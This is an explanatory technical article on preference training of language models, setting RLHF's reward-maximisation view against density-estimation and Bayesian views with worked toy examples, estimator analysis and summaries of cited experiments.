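# Preference Training of Language Models as Reinforcement Learning and as Density Estimation

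## How preference training works, and two ways to describe it

In preference training, developers adjust a language model to fit people's judgements about which of two responses is better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from the web, and usually after instruction tuning, in which it learns from examples to answer a request instead of continuing it. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. The usual account, reflected in that name, is that developers fit a reward model to the judgements and then train the language model as a policy that earns high reward. A second account is statistical. It treats the judgements as data produced by a probability distribution over responses, and training as either estimating that distribution or moving the language model towards a stated target. The two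 accounts share most of their mathematics but can lead developers to different decisions, such as how close to keep the new model to the old one or what to do when annotators disagree.

Preference training is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with revisions up to November 2026, covers it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Training with verifiable rewards has taken a growing share of computing power but has not replaced preference training. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences.

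### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

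For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses and generates a response by sampling from it. Pretraining directly raises the probability of text that people wrote.

Reinforcement learning calls the same object a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward. Lambert explains that developers fit language models into this scheme by treating the prompt as the situation and the entire response as one action. The episode ends after that action because the response does not determine the next prompt. Little remains of the long chains of decisions that reinforcement learning was developed to handle. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) start from this change of vocabulary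 between pretraining and preference training, and ask whether it has led researchers to overlook useful tools from probability modelling.

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and that before preference training the model assigns them probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. This starting model is called the reference model, π_ref, and is usually the instruction-tuned model.

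### Collecting comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Their contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per comparison on average. Contractors could also mark the clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text and asked people to choose the best of four continuations or summaries. They had first tried asking for absolute scores, but people struggled to make fine numerical distinctions consistently.

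Annotators today usually compare two responses side by side. Some developers ask for a graded answer, such as a point on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but they commonly reduce it to which response won. A win is only relative, because the annotator marks one response as less bad even when both are wrong.

These judgements are noisy. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of choices for sentiment and 46% for summaries of Reddit posts. A usable model of such data has to predict how often one response beats another, because a rule that the better response always wins would not fit.

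### The Bradley-Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard rule in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that it wins a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If one writes each strength as e^r, where r is a score that can be any number, the probability that A beats B becomes

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

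where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Psychologists know the same rule as the Luce choice rule. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, whose differences predict who will win.

In the Bradley-Terry model, only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The model also excludes cycles, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. In their survey of training methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that human preferences do contain cycles, because different qualities decide different comparisons. Bradley-Terry is therefore a choice model, an assumption about how people turn their tastes into choices. Christiano and colleagues altered it by assuming that an annotator answers at random 10%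 of the time, because plain Bradley-Terry implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in quality grows, and they did not expect that of people.

In the toy case, suppose the annotator has an implicit preference distribution p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) over responses A, B and C, and chooses between any two in proportion to these numbers. A then beats B with probability 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3, A beats C with probability 6/7, and B beats C with probability 3/4. The rewards ln 6, ln 3 and 0 reproduce these probabilities because their exponentials, 6, 3 and 1, are in the same ratios as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

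Nobody observes these rewards. A developer estimates them with a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. The training loss for each comparison is the cross-entropy, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual outcome:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

If annotators are inconsistent, A might win two thirds of many comparisons with B. A reward gap of zero predicts an even split and gives an average loss of 0.69. A gap of 3 predicts that A wins 95% of the time, and the average loss rises to 1.05 because each win for B now adds a large loss. The average loss is lowest, at 0.64, when the gap is ln 2, which predicts that A wins exactly two thirds of the time. Minimizing this loss therefore fits the gap to the observed win rate, and the best gap is infinite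 only if A wins every time.

### Maximising reward under a KL penalty

In the second stage the developer samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

E[r] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where E[r] is the expected reward of responses drawn from the model in training, π. The other term charges the model for moving away from its starting point, and the number β sets the price.

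The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same responses,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)).

The KL divergence between P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Exchanging P and Q changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and the order matters when comparing a model with a target. Forward KL, KL(target || model), averages over responses drawn from the target, so it is large when the model gives very little probability to a response that is common under the target. Reverse KL, KL(model || target), averages over the model's responses, so a response the model never produces adds nothing to the sum.

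The two directions of KL can rank models in opposite orders. With p* as the target, a model that always answers A has an infinite forward KL, because it gives B and C no probability, but its reverse KL is only ln(1/0.6), about 0.51. The reference model, which spreads its probability across the answers but gives C the most, has a forward KL of 0.50 and a reverse KL of 0.59, so it is closer to p* than the other model by forward KL but farther by reverse KL.

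The training objective penalizes divergence from π_ref. Ziegler and colleagues took this penalty from earlier work on dialogue and gave several reasons for it. The reward model was trained on samples from the original language model, so its scores were reliable only for similar text. The penalty also encouraged variety. In their story-continuation tasks, it helped define the task as well, because annotators judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vividly descriptive, while the penalty kept it coherent and on topic. With 5,000 comparisons, annotators preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a penalty of this kind.

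For any positive β, the exact optimum of the objective has a known form, the reward-tilted distribution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response starts with its probability under the reference model and gains or loses according to its reward. In the toy case with β = 1, one multiplies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 by 6, 3 and 1. This gives 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and division by their sum, 2.6, yields about (0.46, 0.35, 0.19). With β = 0.1 the multipliers are the tenth powers of 6, 3 and 1. The tenth power of 6 is about 60 million and that of 3 about 59,000, so the optimum is (0.9985, 0.0015, almost 0). If there is no penalty at all, the optimum is to answer A every time. As Raheja and Pochhi note, unpenalised maximisation always puts the whole probability on the top-scoring response, and it does so however narrow the lead.

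The numbers from the toy case don't carry over directly to real training, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts, but they had first rescaled their rewards to a variance of one on samples from the reference model. Their small values of β do not imply a near-certain answer like the one in the toy case.

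A trained network may also stop well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a known reward, the output of a classifier for positive reviews. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by e^(r/β). After two million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, their policy's reward was still clearly below the optimum at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

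### What the reward model learns and what the policy step does

The statistical account makes two easily confused claims about this pipeline. They concern different stages, and one can be true when the other is false.

The density-estimation view is about the reward model. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if annotators follow the Luce choice rule, a perfectly fitted reward equals the logarithm of p*, up to a constant. In the toy case, exponentiating the rewards gives 6, 3 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives back (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). One could then use this distribution as the language model itself, without searching for high reward. Proponents of this view accept that whether annotators follow the Luce choice rule is an empirical question.

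The distribution-matching view is about the policy step. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that maximising reward under the KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from π to the reward-tilted distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a policy's shortfall from the best attainable score is exactly β times that divergence. In the toy case with β = 1, the best attainable score is ln 2.6, or 0.956. A model that answered according to p* would earn an expected reward of 1.405 and incur a penalty of 0.498, for a score of 0.906. The shortfall, 0.049, equals the reverse KL from p* to (0.46, 0.35, 0.19). The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes this divergence, which measures how far the model still is from the target, from the one in the penalty, which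 measures how far it has moved from its starting point.

The distribution-matching view holds for any reward, including one based on word count or on whether a program passed its tests. A developer can also choose the reward to reach a particular target distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses the logarithm of the ratio of the desired distribution to the reference model as the reward. In the toy case those rewards are ln 3, 0 and −ln 5, and at β = 1 they turn (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) into exactly (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

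A Bradley-Terry reward model, however, gives different rewards and so leads to a different distribution. If r is the logarithm of p*, the reward-tilted distribution is proportional to π_ref · (p*)^(1/β). The result still depends on the reference model, and a small β exaggerates the annotator's preferences. One can therefore accept both claims and still deny that ordinary preference training reproduces p*. Even if the reward model has estimated p* correctly, maximising the reward without a penalty discards everything in the estimate except which response is most probable.

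Routine rescaling of rewards is harmless for the policy step, because a change in β can undo it. But for density estimation, rescaling changes the distribution that the rewards represent. Halving the toy rewards, for example, makes their normalised exponentials roughly (0.47, 0.33, 0.19), which is no longer the annotator's distribution.

These are the possible outcomes for the toy case, each with its expected reward and its divergence from the reference model in nats.

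| Distribution | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Pure reward maximisation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.79 | 1.61 |
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 1.21 | 0.25 |
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | almost 0 | 1.79 | 1.60 |
| Density estimation | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.40 | 0.50 |

At β = 0.1, the penalised optimum is almost the same as the result of pure maximisation. At β = 1, it gives C almost twice the share that the annotator's distribution does, because the reference model already favoured C.

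## The KL penalty as Bayesian updating

Ziegler and colleagues added the KL penalty as a practical safeguard, to keep text coherent and close to the samples the reward model was trained on. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argue that the penalty turns reward maximisation into Bayesian inference: the reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. They also conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. The Bayesian interpretation follows from a short proof. The conclusion about reinforcement learning is less secure because it depends on experiments with a rival method.

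### Why reward alone favours a single response

Unpenalised training favours a single response because expected reward is an average weighted by the model's probabilities, which is highest when all the weight is on the largest reward. In the toy case, moving one percentage point of probability from B to A adds 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007, to the expected reward. The gain is the same whether B starts at 30% or at 1%, so the expected reward keeps rising until B has no probability left. If two responses tie for the highest reward, every way of dividing the probability between them gives the same expected reward, including giving one of them none.

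A more accurate reward would not prevent this collapse. Suppose people ask for a bedtime story, and the reward model's scores exactly match how much readers like each possible story. One story still has the highest score, and the optimal policy returns that story to everyone. Korbak, Perez and Buckley therefore distinguish this collapse from reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward, and from poor exploration, in which it never tries the best responses. Better exploration only makes it easier for the model to find the one response it will settle on.

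For a translation or a summary, a single best output may be what the user wants. Korbak, Perez and Buckley accept that there is a case for this, but answer that a full distribution can also be used to measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. The second argument is weaker, because it concerns the most probable output rather than the one with the highest reward, which would be good by definition if the reward were perfect.

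### Rewriting the penalised objective

The KL divergence from π to π_ref is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own responses. One can therefore write the whole penalised objective, J, as a single average:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ].

Taking β outside the average turns r into r/β, which is the logarithm of e^(r/β). This gives

J(π) = β E_π[ log(π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) − log π(y) ].

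The product π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) is the reward-tilted distribution before normalisation. If π_tilt stands for the normalised version and Z for the sum of the product over all responses, the product equals Z × π_tilt(y). Since log Z is the same for every response, it comes out of the average:

J(π) = β[ log Z − E_π[log(π(y)/π_tilt(y))] ] = β[ log Z − KL(π || π_tilt) ].

Z depends on the reference model, the rewards and β, but not on π. Training can therefore raise the objective only by lowering the reverse KL from π to π_tilt. This divergence is never negative, which follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π_tilt/π and averaging over π gives −KL ≤ 0. The objective thus reaches its maximum, β log Z, only at π_tilt.

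In the toy case with β = 1, a model that has collapsed to always answering A gets the highest possible reward, 1.79, but a KL penalty of 1.61 reduces its score to 0.18. The untrained reference model has no penalty and scores higher, at 0.69. The maximum score is ln 2.6, or about 0.96, and each model falls short of it by exactly its reverse KL divergence from π_tilt, which is 0.77 for the collapsed model and 0.27 for the reference model.

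Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, published this proof for any positive β. Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the optimum without deriving it. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, reaches the same formula by calculus, setting the objective's derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. This gives log(π/π_ref) = r/β + constant, which is the reward-tilted distribution. Fan's derivation identifies only the best policy, whereas the identity above ranks all of them. The ranking matters because a real network cannot represent every distribution. Among those it can represent, the one with the highest objective has the lowest reverse KL to π_tilt.

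The penalised reward, r − β log(π/π_ref), has an unusual feature for reinforcement learning: it changes as the model changes. The general formula for the gradient of an expected reward R is

∇E_π[R] = E_π[R ∇log π] + E_π[∇R].

The term with R ∇log π makes well-rewarded samples more likely. The term with ∇R accounts for changes in the reward itself, and it is absent when the reward is fixed. For the KL penalty it equals −β E_π[∇log π], and Korbak and colleagues point out that this is zero, because

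E_π[∇log π] = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore treat the penalty as part of the reward and still follow the correct gradient.

### Prior, evidence and posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and normalises the result. The reward-tilted distribution has the same form, with π_ref as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley make the comparison literal by setting β = 1 and introducing a yes-or-no variable O, which says whether a response y is optimal and is "yes" with probability e^r(y). They require every reward to be zero or negative so that these probabilities don't exceed 1. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them meets this condition without changing the optimum.

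In the toy case, subtracting ln 6 from each reward and exponentiating gives probabilities of 1, 1/2 and 1/6 for A, B and C. If we draw responses from the reference model and keep every A, half of the Bs and a sixth of the Cs, we keep about 43% of the draws. The kept responses are 46% A, 35% B and 19% C, which is the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1. The Bayesian reading is most natural when the reward is itself a log probability. If r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that y is inoffensive, the optimum at β = 1 is the reference model conditioned on the response being inoffensive.

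The same setup explains the link to variational inference, a standard method for approximating a posterior that is too large to compute. The overall probability of O is the sum of π_ref(y) e^r(y) over all possible responses, and nobody can carry out that sum for a language model. For any other distribution π, however,

log p(O) = log Σ π(y) · [π_ref(y) e^r(y) / π(y)]
≥ Σ π(y) log[π_ref(y) e^r(y) / π(y)]
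= E_π[r] − KL(π || π_ref).

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Statisticians call the last line the evidence lower bound and approximate the posterior by adjusting π to raise it. This bound is also the preference-training objective with β = 1, so maximising reward under a KL penalty is a form of variational inference.

In preference training, the developer chooses the strength of the evidence by setting β, whereas in ordinary Bayesian statistics an assumption about how the data arose fixes the likelihood. Halving β squares e^(r/β), which has the same effect as counting the evidence twice. Compared with β = 1, setting β = 0.1 has the effect of counting it ten times. Fan therefore calls the result a generalised or Gibbs posterior and e^(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. With a small enough β, almost all of the posterior's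 probability goes to the response or responses with the highest reward, so the target itself can have little variety.

The Bayesian form implies that, at the optimum, a response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability however high its reward, and responses with equal rewards keep exactly the relative frequencies they had under the reference model. These properties help explain why the penalty can preserve fluency and variety that the reward does not measure, if training gets close to the optimum.

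### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak, Perez and Buckley value the Bayesian account mainly because it separates modelling from inference. Modelling means choosing the distribution that the system should have, and inference means finding a way to sample from that distribution or one near it. A developer can make either choice without settling the other.

For a dialogue system that must never swear, for example, the developer can define the target distribution by giving swearing responses zero probability and leaving the relative probabilities of all the others unchanged. The developer can then fine-tune the model towards this target or use rejection sampling, which draws responses from the original model until one contains no swear words. In the Bayesian account, both methods approximate the same posterior, though they look unrelated in the reward-maximisation view because rejection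 sampling involves no training. They differ in how much computation they need and when. If only one response in 10,000 is acceptable, rejection sampling needs about 10,000 draws for every answer, whereas fine-tuning requires most of its computation once, during training.

The division also distinguishes a poor approximation from a wrong target. Ziegler and colleagues' policy fell short of the known optimum because it approximated a sound target poorly. If a reward model gives high scores to bad text, the target itself is wrong, and approximating it more closely makes the policy worse.

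Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, used this division to steer agents whose underlying models are available only through a commercial interface. They cannot train such a model but can sample from it, so they treat it as the prior. Their program runs several copies of the agent in parallel and, at chosen steps, drops the less promising copies and duplicates the better ones, using a small separate model to predict future reward. With enough copies and accurate predictions, the result approximates a sample from the KL-penalised optimum. On simulated shopping, science experiments and crafting, the method did better than prompting alone. With enough computation while the agent runs, it also outperformed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that needs access to a model's weights. In these experiments, however, Hwang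 and colleagues could finish by keeping the copy with the highest total reward. Because that step maximises reward, the results support Bayesian sampling as a search method more than they support the posterior as a description of good behaviour.

Training can also keep the same target but change the direction of the divergence. Fan shows that one can draw responses from the reference model, weight each by e^(r/β), and train on them as in ordinary supervised learning. This procedure minimises the forward KL from π_tilt to the model, whereas the usual algorithm minimises the reverse KL. It performed about as well as standard methods on Qwen3 models with matched computing budgets. Fan claims the equivalence only for the target, and does not suggest that practical algorithms reach that target.

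### Setting goals for a whole population of responses

The main evidence against the reward-maximisation view comes from a method that starts from the target. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, call it generation with distributional control; later papers call it generative distributional control, or GDC. The developer lists features of text and the average that each should have. One could require, for example, that every text be about sport and that half of the texts mention a woman. Many distributions meet such conditions, and GDC selects the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Khalifa and colleagues show that this distribution is unique and, when the conditions are averages like the one-half for women, has the form

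target(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …),

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features and each λ is a weight. The program finds the weights by sampling from the original model and adjusting them until the reweighted samples have the desired averages. Their biography model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that they had adapted to Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women 7.4% of the time. To reach one half, every biography of a woman must become 0.926/0.074, or 12.5, times as likely relative to the rest, so λ is ln 12.5, about 2.53.

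The next step trains a model to match the target by minimizing the forward KL divergence. Ordinary supervised training would work if the program could sample from the target directly. Since it can't, it samples from a substitute distribution q, at first the original model, and multiplies each sample's update by target(y)/q(y) to correct for the difference. Whenever the model being trained gets closer to the target than q is, it becomes the new q. Weighting the samples matters for rare features because the original model almost never produces the text that the target requires.

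Korbak and colleagues show that the update does not maximise reward, although it looks like reinforcement learning with a reward of target(y)/π(y). This reward depends on the model, and here the extra gradient term does not vanish. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) × target(y)/π(y) over all responses, which equals the sum of the target. It is therefore the same for every model that gives some probability to every response, so there is nothing to maximise.

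Khalifa and colleagues compared GDC with three forms of reinforcement learning on 17 tasks in which every text should have some property. Nine tasks required a particular word, four a word from a list, and four a certain classifier label, such as "very positive". The first form maximised the share of texts with the property, with nothing to keep the model close to GPT-2. It reached a high score early, but with repetitive text such as "quality performance performance performance". The second used GDC's target function as the reward. The third was KL-penalised training in the style of Ziegler and colleagues.

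The method that maximised the target function is the cleanest comparison, because it differs from GDC mainly in how it uses the same function. In one "very positive" test, all 10,000 of its samples were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!", while each of the listed GDC samples occurred only once. Across all the tasks, GDC stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best overall diversity scores. KL-penalised training satisfied the requirements slightly more often than GDC, but its samples were less diverse and its training was less stable. GDC still did not fully satisfy the requirements after 30,000 steps.

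For goals about a whole population, Khalifa and colleagues moved the averages substantially but often not all the way. These are rounded results from the biography model:

| Goal | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7% | 36% |
| Four topics at once: science | 40% | 2% | 20% |
| Four topics at once: art | 40% | 10% | 32% |
| Four topics at once: business | 10% | 11% | 10% |
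| Four topics at once: sports | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Women, when all texts should be about science | 50% | 7% | 29% |
| Science, in the same experiment | 100% | 1% | 75% |

They ran no reinforcement learning methods on these population-level tasks. Korbak and colleagues didn't either in their follow-up, which used ten tasks, arguing that a reward for one text at a time cannot express such a goal. This is right as a description of the goal, because whether another biography of a man is acceptable depends on how many the model already writes, and a score based on one biography cannot reflect that.

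However, it overstates the limits of KL-penalised training. GDC's target has the same form as the reward-tilted distribution, with λφ in place of r/β. A developer could give a reward of 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other, set β to 1/2.53 (about 0.40), and obtain an optimum in which exactly half the biographies are about women. This combination works only for that starting model. If the model already wrote about women 20% of the time, β would need to be 0.72. Without any penalty, the optimum would contain only biographies of women. Distribution matching thus provides a way to calculate the reward and penalty from the desired result, which the reward-maximisation view lacks. After that calculation, a fixed score and a standard algorithm are enough in principle.

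### Does matching explain the method's success?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley use GDC in what they call a double dissociation argument. In neuropsychology, researchers infer that two abilities are separate if some patients have lost only the first and others only the second. They argue that reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation leads to degenerate text, while GDC minimises a divergence without reinforcement learning and works well. They conclude that divergence minimisation, not reward maximisation, accounts for the success of KL-penalised training.

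The experiments support the claim about degeneration, though less conclusively than the theory does. The rewards measured only whether a text contained a word or received a label, not whether it was grammatical or made sense. A fuller reward might have prevented "performance performance performance", although its optimum would still have been a single text. The evidence for the claim about GDC comes from small models and simple features, with no human preferences involved. Some of the measurements also gave GDC an advantage. One of the main measures was forward KL from GDC's target, which GDC minimises directly, while KL-penalised training aimed at a somewhat different distribution.

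The results for KL-penalised training complicate the argument, because they show that an objective equivalent to divergence minimisation does not guarantee varied samples. In the "very positive" test, the sentence about journalism appeared 4,418 times in its 10,000 samples, and one other sentence appeared 3,560 times. All texts with the property received the same reward, so the reward-tilted distribution should keep their relative frequencies under GPT-2. It could be that concentrated only if GPT-2 already was, and GDC's varied samples suggest that GPT-2 was not. The reinforcement learning algorithm evidently failed to approximate its target, so variety depends on the quality of the optimisation as well as on the objective.

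A more general reply is that the equivalence holds in both directions. The objective J and the negative reverse KL to π_tilt differ only by a constant and the factor β, so they rank all models identically, and no experiment can show that training optimised one rather than the other. A developer can also turn a chosen target into a reward, as in the earlier log-ratio example, if the target covers the same responses as the reference model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley answer that redescribing the result as reinforcement learning happens to be correct, but gives no reason to choose that particular reward and does not extend to GDC. This is a fair point about explanation, but it does not change the mathematics of KL-penalised training.

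GDC can still use tools from reinforcement learning, even though it does not maximise reward. Korbak and colleagues improved it by adding a baseline, a standard technique that subtracts the average reward from each sample's reward to make updates less noisy. On a task that required the word "amazing", the improved version included the word in half of its texts after one million samples, with batches of 256. The original version never reached half with the same batch size.

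Korbak, Perez and Buckley also concede that their view gives limited help with design choices such as hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training. Developers can calculate β in the biography example because they can state the desired share of women, but they have no such target when they want generally better answers. The paper adds that the Bayesian view had not explained why expected reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the divergence from the starting model when Bai and colleagues trained an assistant. The reward-tilted form yields this pattern in the simple case where rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation s under the reference model. Tilting then raises the average reward by s²/β and the divergence by s²/(2β²), so the gain in reward is s times the square root of twice the divergence. This does not establish that a model passes through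 such distributions during training.

### When the code follows a different gradient

The proof concerns the stated objective, and a program can depart from it without any visible error. Nobody can sum over all possible responses to compute the KL penalty, so developers estimate it from samples. Two estimators are in common use, both named after a note by the researcher John Schulman:

k1 = log(π/π_ref)
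k3 = log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1

Both estimators have the correct average over samples from π. Developers often prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) explain that problems arise with the gradient. Changing the model changes both the estimate for each response and the probability of drawing that response. If a program adds the estimate to the loss and relies on automatic differentiation, it accounts only for the change in the estimate.

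For k1, the resulting gradient is ∇log π, whose average is zero. The fact that lets developers treat the penalty as part of the reward also means that k1 in the loss has no effect except to add noise. For k3, the part from the logarithm again averages to zero, and the rest comes from the correction that was meant only to reduce variance. Its average is −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y), the gradient of the forward KL from π_ref to π. The program still pulls the model towards the reference model, but with a different penalty and hence a different optimum:

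π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)),

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the toy case with β = 1, this gives about (0.50, 0.27, 0.23) instead of (0.46, 0.35, 0.19). With β = 0.1 the gap is much larger. The stated objective leaves B with 0.15% and C with almost nothing, but the k3 version gives them about 4% and 3%. Someone who used the reward-tilted formula to predict the trained model's variety would be badly wrong, even if training had converged perfectly.

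Tang and Munos confirmed the difference in small problems where they could calculate both optima. With k3 in the loss, more samples per update brought the policy closer to the forward-KL optimum, while its divergence from the intended optimum levelled off. They found code or pseudocode that does this in the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct and in the papers that introduced and popularised GRPO. For long responses, programs usually add up a separate penalty for each token and ignore how early tokens affect later penalties. With k3, the result is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses, so the formula above is only a guide.

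A program can get the correct gradient by putting k1 in the reward, where the algorithm multiplies it by ∇log π as the theory requires. It can also differentiate half the square of log(π/π_ref), which gives the right gradient even though its average is not the KL divergence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of this squared estimator, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies k3 by a factor that equals one but restores the missing part of the gradient.

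Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how the choice affects larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with several values of β, using a program to check the answers.

| Estimator and placement | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
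| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Close to forward KL for each token | Stable |

Putting k1 in the reward gave better models than putting k3 in the loss, the other stable version. With β = 0.05, its relative advantage averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology for Qwen, and 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences for Llama. Part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty, because a forward and a reverse penalty need not be equally strong at the same β. Shah and colleagues also measured the models' entropy and their divergence from the starting point, but neither explained the gap. In a further test on predicting the behaviour of code, the model did best with no penalty.

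The correct gradient also depends on which model generated the samples. Large training runs often use responses from a slightly older version of the model being trained. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, found that GRPO's penalty doesn't properly correct for this difference. Their method was up to 6 percentage points more accurate than DAPO, a later reinforcement learning method, on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. It also limited the weights on old samples and updated the reference model during training, so the gain can't be attributed to the corrected penalty alone.

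## The reward model as an estimate of the annotator's preferences

The Bayesian account of the policy step takes the reward as given. The density-estimation view of Dumoulin and colleagues concerns the step before it, training the reward model. Density estimation normally starts from samples from the distribution being estimated, but here the developer has only an annotator's choices between pairs of responses.

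The idea that people carry an implicit preference distribution comes from cognitive psychology. In 2007 Adam Sanborn and Thomas Griffiths based an experiment on it. A person picks one of two objects, and the computer then pairs the chosen object with a new one for the next choice. If the person follows the Luce choice rule, the sequence of chosen objects eventually behaves like a series of samples from p*.

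### The theorem and its assumptions

Let q be the process that supplies pairs for comparison. Suppose annotators follow the Luce choice rule and q gives every pair a nonzero probability. Then the reward model's expected loss reaches its minimum exactly when e^r is proportional to p*.

The proof is short. For each pair, the expected cross-entropy is the entropy of the annotator's choice plus the KL divergence from the annotator's choice probabilities to the model's. The reward model cannot change the entropy, so the best it can do is to bring the divergence to zero for every pair. That requires

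σ(r(A) − r(B)) = σ(log p*(A) − log p*(B)).

Since σ is strictly increasing, the differences inside the brackets must be equal, which means that

log p*(A) − r(A) = log p*(B) − r(B).

The left side depends only on A and the right side only on B. If they are equal for every pair, both must equal the same constant, so r is log p* plus a constant.

The pairs don't have to come from p* or a similar distribution, and developers usually draw them from the model they are about to train. The requirement that every pair can appear is stronger than necessary when annotators follow the Luce rule. In the toy case, comparisons of A with B give a reward gap of ln 2, and comparisons of B with C give a gap of ln 3. Adding them gives the correct gap of ln 6 for A over C, even if nobody compares A with C. But the developer then relies on the choice rule for that prediction and has no data to check the prediction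 against. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent log p*, and an optimiser that finds the global minimum.

Dumoulin and colleagues tested the result on a distribution over the numbers from −10 to 10, with 40% of the probability in a narrow peak at −2.5 and 60% in a wider peak at 2.5. A simulated annotator that followed the Luce rule compared 32,768 pairs of numbers drawn uniformly from that range, and a small network with four hidden layers learned a reward from the choices. Exponentiating and normalising the reward recovered both peaks almost exactly. The test confirms that ordinary training can get close to the theoretical minimum when data are plentiful, but it is not evidence about people because the annotator was simulated.

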